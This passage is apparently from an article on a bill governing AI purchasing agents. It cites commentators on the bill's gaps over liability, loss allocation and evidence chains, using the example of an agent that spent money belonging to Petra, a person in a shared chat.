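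Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't determine when an agent's act binds its user or how losses are divided among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers. Luitel adds that it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved in a purchase. Under the bill, an agent's duties are to its user, so the friends would still have to establish whether Petra was a user of the agent that spent her money or just someone in the same chat.
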